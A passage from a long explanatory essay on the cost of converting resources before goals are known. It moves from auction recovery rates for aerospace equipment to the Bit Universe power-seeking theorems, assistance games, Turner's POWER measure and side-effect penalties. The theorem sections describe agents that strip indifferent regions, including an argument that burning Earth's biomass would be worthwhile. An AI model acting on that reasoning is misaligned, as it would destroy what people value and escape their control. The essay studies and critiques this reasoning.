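| Forklifts and loaders | 6 | 42% | 58% |
| Machine tools | 99 | 63% | 37% |
| Instruments | 7 | 63% | 37% |
| Miscellaneous, such as ovens and computers | 8 | 69% | 31% |
| Gantry profilers | 7 | 84% | 16% |

Gantry profilers, the most specialised machines here, are at least 75 feet long and cut large sections of wing and fuselage. Forklifts can lift almost anything, although these were big enough to carry parts of a fuselage. The samples at both ends are very small, but the gap between the two ends is much larger than the statistical error. The three types in the middle are too close to rank. Ramey and Shapiro left two very large structures out of the main estimate because taking them apart was so expensive that they kept only about 4 percent of their value.

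Even 28 cents may be too high, because the sample excludes anything that sold for less than $10,000. Ramey and Shapiro cite a newspaper report of a profiler that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500, a price below that cutoff.

Aerospace firms bought 24 percent of the equipment by value, about 30 times their share of national spending on new equipment, but the rest went to buyers outside the industry. Makers of metal goods and machinery bought 28 percent, and dealers, who may have sold some of it back to aerospace firms, bought 23 percent. One low-speed wind tunnel, capable of winds up to 270 miles per hour, went to a company that rented it out for $900 an hour to designers of bicycle helmets and to architects studying the air flow between buildings. Most of these customers needed only gentle winds, so the tunnel's top speed had no value to them.

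A few machines had become less specialised with time. Only aircraft makers had used them at first, but other manufacturers later found uses for them, and by then nobody made them any more. Some were nearly 50 years old and still sold for a large fraction of their original price. How much value equipment keeps in a new use therefore depends partly on what others have learned to do with it.

### Other industries

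Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, extended the measurement to nearly 50 industries. American companies that reorganise under Chapter 11 bankruptcy must estimate what their assets would fetch if they closed and sold everything, usually over six months to a year. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these estimates from cases filed between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, buildings and equipment would fetch 35 percent of their book value (cost minus depreciation). The average was 62 percent in transportation services but only 19 percent in restaurants, where much of the money has gone into fitting out rented premises.

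These figures are appraisals, not sale prices, and a company that wants to reorganise has some reason to make liquidation look bad. But they agree fairly well with auction results. For aerospace machinery the appraisals average 32 percent, against Ramey and Shapiro's 28. For construction equipment, Kermani and Ma's data imply about 60 percent, and auctions brought 55. Kermani and Ma's average is 43 percent for primary metals and 38 percent for transport equipment, which includes aircraft. These averages cast doubt on the ratings an auctioneer gave Ramey and Shapiro for how easily an industry's equipment sells to other industries, which were 10 out of 10 for aerospace and only 2 for steel.

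Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, rechecked these data and again found an average of 35 percent for physical assets. For intangible assets, such as patents, software and customer lists, they lowered the estimated average from 25 percent to less than 3. Accountants usually leave out intangibles that a company created itself, so Kermani and Ma had counted the proceeds from selling them but not the cost of making them. The corrected rate depends on rough estimates of that cost, but the original rate was clearly too high.

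Baley and Blanco (2025) estimate a much smaller loss in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*. They inferred from the investment behaviour of Chilean manufacturers that firms can resell equipment for only 12 percent less than they pay for it. In their model, even this gap makes firms invest less in good times because they might have to sell at a loss later. The loss is probably smaller than in the auction figures partly because a shrinking firm can sell whatever sells well and keep the rest, while a closing firm has to sell everything. Someone who finds that they want something quite different from what they built for is closer to the closing firm.

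### Why the value disappears

The economist Oliver Williamson called this property *asset specificity*, meaning how much an asset's value depends on one particular use or user. A gantry profiler is highly specific, whereas cash can be used for almost anything. Williamson used the idea to explain why companies often make things themselves. A supplier who builds a machine to serve one customer has little bargaining power afterwards, because the machine is worth much less to anyone else.

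Kermani and Ma tested what makes assets specific. For each industry, they measured the cost of transporting equipment, how fast assets depreciate, and the share of the assets' production cost that goes on design, which indicates customisation. Together with the share of equipment in the total, these measures explain 38 percent of the variation in recovery rates between industries. Customisation matters most, and removing it would raise the recovery rate by a predicted 58 percentage points, against 12 for transport costs and 11 for depreciation. With all three at zero, the model predicts that owners would recover everything. That is a long extrapolation, because no industry is close to zero on all three, but it suggests that most of the loss comes from the physical nature of the assets.

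Economists also call such equipment *putty-clay*. Before it is built, the investment can take any form, like putty, but afterwards it has only one, like fired clay. In the original models, the amount of labour a machine needs becomes fixed, but the idea also applies to the machine's purpose. Ramey and Shapiro end their paper by imagining that someone could break down the wind tunnel at no cost and make its elements into other equipment. The tunnel would then be worth far more than the actual one that left the industry. Half-finished goods can be especially awkward. Kermani and Ma report that lenders often refuse them as security for a loan, presumably because they are no longer raw material and not yet a product.

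Most equipment can be adapted to other uses to some degree. A car manufacturer told Ramey and Shapiro that it had paid 10 or 15 percent extra for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. They point out that even these tools would lose some value when converted unless they were perfectly flexible.

### Loss from form and loss from few buyers

A machine that is physically suited to other work may still sell for a low price because the market for specialised machines is *thin*. Few people want any given machine at any given time, and finding them takes effort, so a seller in a hurry may have to accept a buyer who is a poor match. Two plants in Ramey and Shapiro's records illustrate this. One belonged to a company with plenty of cash, which spent four months negotiating private sales before holding an auction and sold 32 percent of its equipment by value to aerospace firms. The other belonged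 to a heavily indebted company that went straight to auction and sold only 4.6 percent to aerospace firms.

Ramey and Shapiro's estimates for machine tools show roughly how the loss divides. A new machine tool would have sold for about 21 cents per dollar of replacement cost to an outsider and 42 cents to another aerospace firm. Both could use it to cut metal, but the aerospace firm had more use for its size and precision, so the 21-cent gap is mainly a loss from form. The gap probably understates that loss, since aerospace firms had little work at the time. Even a sale within aerospace lost 58 cents. Some of that was the cost of moving and installing the machine, and some may reflect features that suited only the first owner, but much of it was probably due to weak demand and the difficulty of finding a buyer.

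At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino fitted a similar model to 391 sales of used airliners, made while the airline industry was growing and buyers were plentiful. After accounting for age, the discount was about 3 percent and not statistically distinguishable from zero. These aircraft went on flying, so the comparison shows only that equipment need not lose value when it changes owners. The way a machine is sold can also affect its price. NEFA's *September 2025 Market Report* (2025), from an American trade association for equipment finance, put the gap between asking prices and auction values for used equipment at 40 to 49 percent, though sellers do not necessarily get their asking prices.

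An owner who reuses a machine instead of selling it avoids the search for a buyer and the auctioneer's fee, but still bears the loss that comes from the machine being built for a different use. Sale prices may therefore understate how much value survives for that owner. They may also overstate it, because the auctions were open to more than a thousand buyers, each with their own projects, while an owner who keeps the machine can use it only for their own. For example, someone with no interest in metalwork would get nothing from a lathe they couldn't sell.

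Sale prices also leave out the time that equipment was underused before it was sold. At one plant, production and employment fell by about 75 percent in the four years before the company decided to close it. At another time, one of the facilities ran at very low levels for almost a decade without selling any equipment. Ramey and Shapiro think keeping the equipment may have been sensible, because selling would have meant a large and certain loss while demand might still have recovered.

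### A rule for converting early

These measurements make it possible to estimate the cost of converting a resource before knowing what it is for. Suppose that the finished equipment is worth 1 in the right use, that the owner's first choice of use is right with probability *p*, and that a fraction *r* of the value survives a change of use. Early conversion then keeps, on average,

p + (1 − p)r.

An owner who waits until the right use is clear keeps the full value of 1. Converting early loses an expected (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which corresponds to the quasi-option value in the valley example. Early conversion is worthwhile only if the gain from starting sooner exceeds this loss.

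| Share of value that survives | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, as for forklifts | 62% | 79% | 96% |
| 28%, the aerospace average | 35% | 64% | 93% |
| 16%, as for profilers | 24% | 58% | 92% |

The type of equipment matters a great deal to an owner with ten equally likely goals that each need different equipment, but hardly at all to one who is 90 percent sure of its goal.

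At the aerospace average, an owner with an even chance of being right loses, on average, 36 percent of the equipment's value by converting early. If each year's head start is worth 8 percent, converting now pays only when the owner would otherwise wait more than four and a half years to learn whether conversion is right. If the wait is one year, the owner should convert now only if they are at least 89 percent sure.

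If a configured resource keeps all its value when its use changes, *p* drops out and the owner loses nothing by guessing. Such a resource is perfectly goal-neutral. Similarly, Kermani and Ma found that uncertainty discourages companies from investing more strongly where recovery rates are low, and that the estimated effect falls to zero where recovery would be complete.

The rule also shows when flexibility is worth buying. Suppose that paying 10 percent more would raise *r* from 0.28 to 1. The owner then saves 72 percent of the value if the first choice is wrong, so the extra is worth paying when the chance of a wrong choice is above about 14 percent. If flexibility costs 15 percent more, the threshold is about 21 percent.

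The measured values of *r* are only a guide. They are fractions of what equipment costs to replace, but the rule uses a fraction of what the equipment is worth in its best use, which is often more than the replacement cost. For the median bankrupt company in Kermani and Ma's data, the assets sold separately would bring 51 percent of what the company was worth as a working business. The buyers in California also mostly used the machines for similar work, such as making other metal parts, and *r* could be close to zero for goals that are further apart.

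### Tools that help with every later project

Following the rule seems to lead to bad decisions about tools that make later choices possible, as the road into the valley does. The owner of a steelworks may recover less than half its cost by selling it, yet the plant makes steel that people need for bridges, railways and hospitals.

The error is using the resale price as *r*. If the owner planned a railway and now wants a bridge, the steelworks can stay where it is and roll different shapes. *r* should be the steelworks' contribution to the bridge divided by its contribution to the railway, which may be close to 1. Auctions can't measure this, because nobody auctions a machine that is still useful where it stands. If a tool is equally useful for every goal the owner might choose, the owner can't have built it for the wrong one, and its resale price matters only if they give up all of those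 goals.

Low resale prices can also hide benefits to buyers. Ma, Murfin and Pratt, in *Young Firms, Old Capital*, found that start-ups buy a disproportionate share of older firms' used equipment, and that the local supply of it affects how many start-ups form and how they grow. Part of the seller's loss on a cheap machine is the buyer's gain, so society keeps more value than the price suggests, though their result doesn't show how much more.

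This argument justifies a limited amount of early conversion. The first steelworks helps with almost any large project, but the tenth helps only someone who wants a great deal of steel, and neither helps anyone who wanted the hillside left alone. Some tools are also specialized, such as a gantry profiler, which is useful mostly for building aircraft.

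## A toy universe in which order can be burned only once

The price of a second-hand machine depends on how hard it is to find a buyer as well as on what the machine can do. In a mathematical model, we can leave out buyers and count exactly what each conversion uses up. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses such a model to make precise the argument that agents with most goals have reason to gather resources. Its example is an imaginary world, the Bit Universe, whose only raw material is order. The agent in this world knows its goal from the start, but we can change the example slightly to see what happens when it doesn't.

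### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each time step, the agent takes an action in every region, and a fixed rule works out the region's next state from its present state and that action. The agent also holds a pool of resources. It can allot each resource to one region at a time, and the resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there. The pool then changes as follows:

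next pool = resources not allotted + resources that the regions return.

The agent judges the universe by its final state, adding up a separate value for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

It chooses whichever strategy makes this total largest.

Resources here include matter, energy, machines and techniques. A technology is a resource that lets the agent swap some resources for others. For example, if the pool contained a steelworks, the agent could turn ore into steel.

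A *null action* returns nothing that the agent did not put in. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that always returns everything the agent put in and at least once returns something extra. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to start is a *free lunch*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because they take energy to build and later return it. Their definition requires every action to return its inputs within a single time step, so the panels qualify only if a step is long enough for them to generate the energy used to build them.

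Smelting is not a "cheap lunch", because the ore cannot be recovered. The theorems therefore show when an agent will take resources from a region, but not when it should convert the resources it already has.

### Why an indifferent agent takes what it can use

An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's possible states equally. Suppose such an agent has an optimal strategy that takes nothing from the region, and a cheap lunch is available there that uses only resources the strategy leaves idle. Theorem 1 implies that adding the lunch gives another optimal strategy. At every step the pool contains at least as much as it would have otherwise, so the agent can still take every action it planned elsewhere and leave any extra resources unallotted.

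Theorem 1 shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the resources, while Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it must take some. Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve in all the other regions without resources from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan worth more than *u*, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. A strategy that took nothing could achieve at most *u* elsewhere, and an agent indifferent to this region gains nothing by leaving it as it was.

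Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region, up to a limit. Let Δ be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. If the resources would raise the total value elsewhere by more than Δ, the agent takes some of them, even if doing so turns the region from its best state to its worst. For example, if Δ = 10, the agent takes resources whenever the gain elsewhere is 11. If the gain is only 9, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes any, because the harm to the region could be more or less than 9.

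Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the agent as stripping the region, but Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that it takes something. How much it takes depends on how long the surplus stays useful.

They argue that Earth would be worth stripping. A square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, so burning everything alive on a piece of land would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent unsure whether people wanted a forest would give up little energy by not burning it, but much more by not covering the ground with solar collectors.

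Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that nobody should be surprised if an agent that cares nothing for humanity treats it badly. Thorstad adds that designers choose how much the agent cares about each region and could give the human region a large weight. The agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as evidence that AI will be dangerous. But a large weight helps people only if the agent also values the right states of their region, and designers can't specify those states for people who have not yet decided what they want.

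### The Bit Universe

Each region of the Bit Universe contains the same number of bits, *m*. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where 0 and 1 are two kinds of order and X is disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the bit into X for ever. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In each region it can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit per time step. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives 1s in some regions more weight than 1s in others. (Thorstad's summary treats a 0 as already spent, but in the original the agent can burn either kind.)

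Order can serve as fuel. If every molecule of a gas is in the left half of a container, the gas can do work as it spreads out. *Causality* (2016) treats the position of each molecule as a bit and gives the work available from *N* zeros as *NkT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) traces the idea to Bennett, who described a tape full of zeros as a fuel that does work as it becomes random.

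Burning a bit is a free lunch by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's definition, since it requires no resources and returns one unit of energy. The region permanently loses some of its order, but that order was never in the agent's pool, so the loss doesn't count under the definition.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region but not to the others, which contain at least *m* 0s between them at the start. Every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in the ignored region, or all but one, because a strategy that leaves two of them unburned can always be improved. If any 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to flip that 0 to a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit there, because the ignored region has not supplied enough energy to flip all the 0s. It could have burned one of the two spare bits instead, and used the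 other to ensure that the bit it saved ended up as a 1.

Even if the agent cares about the region, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns or flips the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion that the agent never leaves the region alone, whatever its values, is slightly too strong. If the region already consists of 1s and has the highest weight, burning any of them would lower the total, so the agent leaves them alone. It interferes with 0s because it never values them, however much weight it gives the region.

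### Twelve bits for an undecided principal

This example is not in the paper. An agent is looking after twelve bits, all 0, for a principal, the person it acts for. The principal will later want either all 1s or all 0s, with equal probability, and each bit in the desired state counts as correct. The agent will learn which state the principal wants at least seven steps before the end, so it will have time to burn six bits and flip the other six.

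If the agent waits and the principal wants 0s, all twelve bits are already correct. If the principal wants 1s, the agent burns six bits and uses the energy to flip the other six. Waiting therefore gives twelve or six correct bits, an average of nine.

The agent could instead burn six bits now and store the energy. It could then keep or flip the remaining six 0s, so it would end up with 6 correct bits whether the principal wants 0s or 1s. Or it could burn six bits and flip the other six to 1s immediately. That gives 6 correct bits if the principal wants 1s, but only 3 if the principal wants 0s, because the agent has to burn three of the 1s to flip the other three back.

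| Plan | Principal wants 1s | Principal wants 0s | Average | Average if the agent never learns which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Burn six bits and store the energy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Convert to six 1s | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

An agent that will never learn what the principal wants should leave the bits alone. It then has twelve correct bits half the time and none the other half, an average of 6. The quasi-option value is therefore 9 − 6 = 3. Conversion is less final here than development is in Traeger's model, and learning is still worth 1.5 after conversion.

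The quasi-option value depends on the probability *p* that the principal will want 1s. Waiting is worth 12 − 6*p*, while the best an agent can do without learning is the larger of 12(1 − *p*) and 6*p*. The difference is largest at *p* = ⅔, where it is 4. At that probability, an agent that could not learn would have no reason to prefer leaving the bits alone to converting them.

### Why storing energy is not neutral

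Burning bits for energy can favor one goal over another, even though stored energy seems ideal for someone who hasn't chosen a goal because it can be used to make any pattern. In the example, the agent ends up with six 0s and six units of energy, which are worth 6 whichever goal the principal chooses. But a principal who wants 0s lost six correct bits in the burning, while one who wants 1s lost nothing, so the agent made its holdings equally useful for both goals only by making them less useful for one.

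This loss arises because the principal no longer has the original state, which had value under one of the possible goals and which no amount of energy can restore to the burned bits. The ability to respond to news is unchanged, since learning is worth 3 both before and after the agent stores the energy.

The loss disappears if the bits that the agent burns don't matter to any possible goal. Suppose six of the twelve 0s are in a region the principal will not care about under either goal. Waiting then gives 6 correct bits whichever goal the principal chooses, and so does burning those six bits now and storing the energy. Converting the other six to 1s at once still gives only 4.5 on average. Theorem 1 extends to an undecided principal in the same way. If a region doesn't matter to any possible goal, a cheap lunch there leaves the agent at least as able to achieve each goal.

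Waiting is never worse than the other two plans, even if the principal may want some other pattern of 0s and 1s. Tarsney defines one position as at least as powerful as another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does. An agent with twelve 0s can still burn six of them later, and an agent with stored energy can make six 1s. Neither step can be fully reversed, so waiting ranks above storing and storing ranks above converting. Unlike many positions, these three are easy to rank because each includes all the possibilities of the next.

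### How much depends on the assumptions

A reader of *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online summary of the paper, objected that a toy model cannot prove a claim about the world. The reader expected instrumental convergence to hold in many such models, but wanted to know how sensitive the result was to changes in the model and how relevant the model was to reality. The same questions apply to the advantage of waiting.

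The quasi-option value and the loss from converting early both depend partly on the energy needed to flip a bit. Suppose one unit of energy could flip five bits. Waiting would then give 12 or 10 correct bits, an average of 11. Burning two bits and storing the energy would give 10 under both goals, while converting at once would give 10 or 8, an average of 9. The quasi-option value rises from 3 to 5, but the loss from converting early falls from 4.5 to 2. Better technology can therefore make learning more valuable while reducing the loss from acting before learning.

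If flipping consumed nothing, the agent could turn all twelve 0s into 1s and back again, and would lose nothing by converting early. Idealised physics is closer to this case than to the original rules. According to *Causality*, the first *N* binary digits of π have the same work value as *N* zeros, because a reversible process can turn one string into the other. The loss from flipping in the original rules is better understood as representing the waste in practical manufacturing. Better machines can reduce that waste, but they can't turn an X back into a particular lost bit.

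The Bit Universe also has no tools, although the general model allows them. Suppose the agent can spend two units of energy on a tool that lets it flip five bits per unit. Building the tool in advance gives 10 correct bits if the principal wants 0s and 8 if the principal wants 1s, an average of 9. Building it only after learning that the principal wants 1s gives 12 correct bits for 0s and 8 for 1s, an average of 10. If the tool took too long to build after the agent learned the goal, building it early would be as good as never building it. Unlike a steelworks that serves many projects, this tool is useless if the principal wants 0s.

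The agent gets no credit for producing 1s early, and unburned bits and unused energy don't degrade, so it has no reason to hurry. Theorems 2 and 3 show that an agent will take resources at some point, but not necessarily as soon as it can. Omohundro argues for acquiring resources early because the agent can then use them for longer and keep them from others, but these reasons depend on features that the Bit Universe leaves out.

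Decay would be one reason to burn bits early. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the unburned bits will turn into X before the news arrives, but stored energy does not decay. Burning one bit early then gains *d*/2 of a correct bit if the principal wants 1s, and loses 1 − *d* if the principal wants 0s. With equal odds, burning early is better than waiting only if *d* is more than two-thirds. If stored energy leaks away and bits do not decay, the case for waiting gets stronger.

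A rival could also destroy the advantage of waiting by burning the bits first. The model has only one agent, and treats anyone else as part of a region whose response the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this limit. They also say that their agent is unrealistically good at finding the best strategy and stands outside the world it acts on, so it needs no energy to wait.

The model also simplifies by dividing the universe into separate regions. Real physics has no such boundaries, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, and many goals don't add up region by region. If a principal wants at least one of ten regions left untouched, the agent can strip any nine without loss, but stripping the tenth defeats the goal. No sum of separate regional values can represent this. In the twelve-bit example, each of the first six bits burned early reduces the expected number of correct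 bits by one half. With a goal like the ten-region one, early burning may lose nothing at first and a great deal later, much as the quasi-option tax on developing a valley rises with each hectare.

The most important assumption is that the agent has one fixed, known goal. In the original theorems, nothing the agent learns can change what it wants, so there is no quasi-option value from learning about goals. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later power-seeking theorems build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Those theorems concern what holds for most possible reward functions, but the agent still has a definite reward to pursue, and the person uncertain about it is someone predicting the agent.

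Uncertainty about goals does not always favour waiting, either. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, study a society using up a fixed stock, such as oil. At some unknown date, the value people get from consuming it will be multiplied by a factor that may be above or below one. If the factor averages one, the society should consume the stock exactly as it would if preferences would never change. It should save extra only if the possibility that people will want the oil more outweighs the possibility that they will want it less.

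Unlike in the twelve-bit example, the news changes how much people want the oil but not what they would do with it. If the principal were certain to want 1s but might care about them a lot or a little, the agent would burn six bits and flip six either way, so learning which would be worth nothing. Beltratti and colleagues also consider an environment, such as a forest, that people value for itself as well as for what they can consume from it. Uncertainty about future preferences can then justify preserving either more or less of it, depending on the likelihood and size of each possible change.

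## An assistant that does not yet know what its user wants

The agent in the twelve-bit example did best by leaving everything alone until it knew its principal's goal. An assistant can often do better than just waiting, because many goals share their early steps. Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, gave an example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it.

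Making the crust irreversibly converts the flour and butter, but it is neutral between the three pies. The robot can identify in advance that adding the filling will end this neutrality. If Alice might have wanted bread, though, neutrality ended earlier, when the butter went into the flour.

The plan works because the robot treats asking a question as one of its actions. In *reward learning*, one part of a system estimates what the person wants, and another part then acts on the estimate. The second part can't ask questions, so it would have to bake based on its best guess. In an *assistance game*, the robot assumes that only the human knows the goal, and it plans its actions and questions together.

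A robot that plans its questions and actions together can also work out which questions to leave out. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn all its owner's preferences and asks where the owner would hide if Martians landed. A robot that plans ahead can save that question until Martians seem likely. Similarly, an assistant looking after raw materials needs to ask about a goal only before taking a step that would rule it out.

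### Narrowing down the goals

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced assistance games in 2016. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, they were responding to problems with a naive plan to align AI by inferring human values from a huge record of human behaviour and then training an AI to maximise them.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build things in Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. They measure the assistant by its *assistance regret*, the gap between the pair's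 total results and what the best joint plan would have achieved. This kind of guarantee suits repeated tasks such as making breakfast, where the assistant can correct a mistake the next day, better than decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a dam.

Other recent work trains assistants to ask better questions. *ADAPT* (2025) tested language models on kitchen tasks, such as making eggs or cereal, for simulated users with unstated preferences. Llama 3.1-70B did not keep to those preferences. Training a model to ask informative questions increased how often it satisfied new users' preferences by 8.6 percent. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) includes a test in which a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen. The relevant features of its path are the distance from the stove, the distance from a cat, and whether the blade points at the cat. The test also includes irrelevant features,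 which are the distances from a mug, a Lego piece and a Rubik's cube.

All of this assumes that the user has an answer to give. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like. A person chooses repeatedly among options, like slot machines with unknown payouts, and learns what each is worth by trying it. The robot sees which options the person picks but not how much the person enjoys them. In the main version, the person suggests an option, the robot takes that one or another, and the person sees the result (*Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*). The paper found that people who choose better on their own do not always do better with the robot's help, because some ways of choosing reveal more about what the person has learned.

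An assistant that only kept options open would not help such a person learn what she likes. If Alice has never tasted blueberries, the robot should perhaps bake three small tarts with different fillings. This would use up some flour, but Alice would find out which filling she prefers. Developing a tenth of the valley to find out what the rest is worth follows the same reasoning.

*Learning known information when the information is not actually known* raises the deeper objection that people have clear preferences only within partial, simplified pictures of the world, and that some later process has to combine these preferences into a goal. If so, the user may not yet have a goal for the assistant to discover. Better questions can shorten the list of goals the assistant must stay neutral between, but they can't rule out goals the user has not yet formed.

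### Averaging over goals

An assistant that means to keep options open needs some way to measure how much an action would close off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as the average, over a distribution of goals, of the best result an agent could achieve from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

*R* is a reward function, which represents a goal by giving every state a number, and E averages over the distribution of reward functions. *V*\* is the total reward the best plan would collect starting from state *s*, where each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

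In a small example, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, each with two states. It can stay indefinitely in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Being shut down has a POWER of ½, because the agent gets the same random number forever. In the right-hand room, POWER is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In the left-hand room, it is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers the other state has to keep leaving it.

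POWER assumes that the agent knows its goal when it acts. An agent that entered the right-hand room and never learned its reward function could expect only ½, no more than if it had shut down. The room's whole advantage of one-sixth is therefore the value of learning the goal. It is the average of the best results minus the best average result, the same comparison that defines quasi-option value. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that the value of information about the reward is never negative.

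Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent loses almost nothing by taking a step that it can quickly undo. This holds only if undoing the step restores everything, including any fuel it used.

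### Four uses for a stock of steel

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the chosen distribution over goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shut-down state has the most POWER.

Suppose an owner of raw steel may later want a bridge, a warehouse, a pipeline or a ship. Raw steel is worth 1 for each goal. Girders are worth 1 for the bridge, 0.4 for the warehouse and 0.1 for either the pipeline or the ship. A mixed stock of beams, plates and tubes is worth 0.5 for each goal.

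| Form of the steel | Bridge | Warehouse | Pipeline | Ship | Average with equal weights | Average with 90% on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw steel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Girders | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Mixed stock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the owner gives the goals equal weight, making girders lowers the average from 1 to 0.4, so the owner should make them early only if the head start is worth more than 60 percent of the steel's value. If the owner is 90 percent sure of the bridge and divides the remaining weight equally among the other goals, the average falls only to 0.92. With the same steel, mill and girders, the head start then has to be worth only more than 8 percent of the steel's value.

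Raw steel is at least as good as girders in every column, so no choice of weights can reverse that ranking. But girders have a higher average than mixed stock if the bridge has more than 37.5 percent of the weight, and a lower one if the bridge has less. An assistant that has to start converting now must therefore take a position on how likely each goal is.

Giving every goal equal weight does not avoid this, because the result still depends on how someone draws up the list. If someone replaces "bridge" with ten kinds of bridge, and girders suit all ten, the list grows to thirteen goals and the girders' average rises from 0.4 to 0.82, although the steel has not changed.

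Treating all outcomes alike doesn't settle the matter either. Tarsney's proof that no measure of power can rank every pair of options uses two positions that favour no outcome over any other. Each has four possible outcomes. In the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. Someone who would be happy with anything except one disaster is certain of a good result in the first position and gets one five times out of six in the second. Someone who would be happy with only one outcome gets it a third of the time in the first and half the time in the second. To choose between these positions for an undecided user, an assistant needs to know whether that user is likely to be easy or hard to please.

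The weights might come from evidence about people. On TalkRL, Shah discusses another of his papers, in which a robot infers people's preferences from the state of the world when it arrives. A vase is easy to break and hard to mend, so finding one intact in a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to break it. The robot can learn more about what people want from the survival of things that are harder to restore. It has to know how the world works to draw these conclusions.

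Shah acknowledges that a robot using this method would conclude from Western countries' actions that they care a great deal about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. The robot would also learn little from a place that people have never been able to change. An asteroid may be untouched because people value it that way or because nobody could get there.

### Penalties for closing off options

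Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to build a concern for lost options directly into an agent's reward. They wanted an agent crossing a room to avoid breaking a vase, without anyone having to write a rule about vases, while an agent making an omelette could still break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the general form:

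total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state).

The baseline is the state used for comparison, *d* measures how far the agent has departed from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that departure. Unlike a ban, the penalty allows an irreversible step if the task is important enough.

The simplest version of *d* measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It equals 1 if the agent is already at *y*, and is multiplied by γᵣ for each step needed to get there. The penalty is 1 − *R*(current; baseline). If γᵣ is 1, there is no penalty for a change the agent could eventually undo, however long that would take. If γᵣ is 0.95, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.6. The undiscounted version roughly tracks physical irreversibility, while the discounted one is closer to economic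 irreversibility, although it counts only time and not materials.

This penalty failed in a simple *gridworld*, a simulated floor divided into squares. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to one side and could push it back later. But after pushing it back, the agent would be on the far side of the box, so neither route lets the agent and the box both return to their starting positions. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, which gives the agent no reason to take the safer one.

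Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state and not just the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The penalty averages the loss of reachability over all |S| states *s*. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so this push now gets a larger penalty than pushing the box aside.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions:

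d = (1/|𝓡|) × Σ |Vᵣ(baseline) − Vᵣ(current)|.

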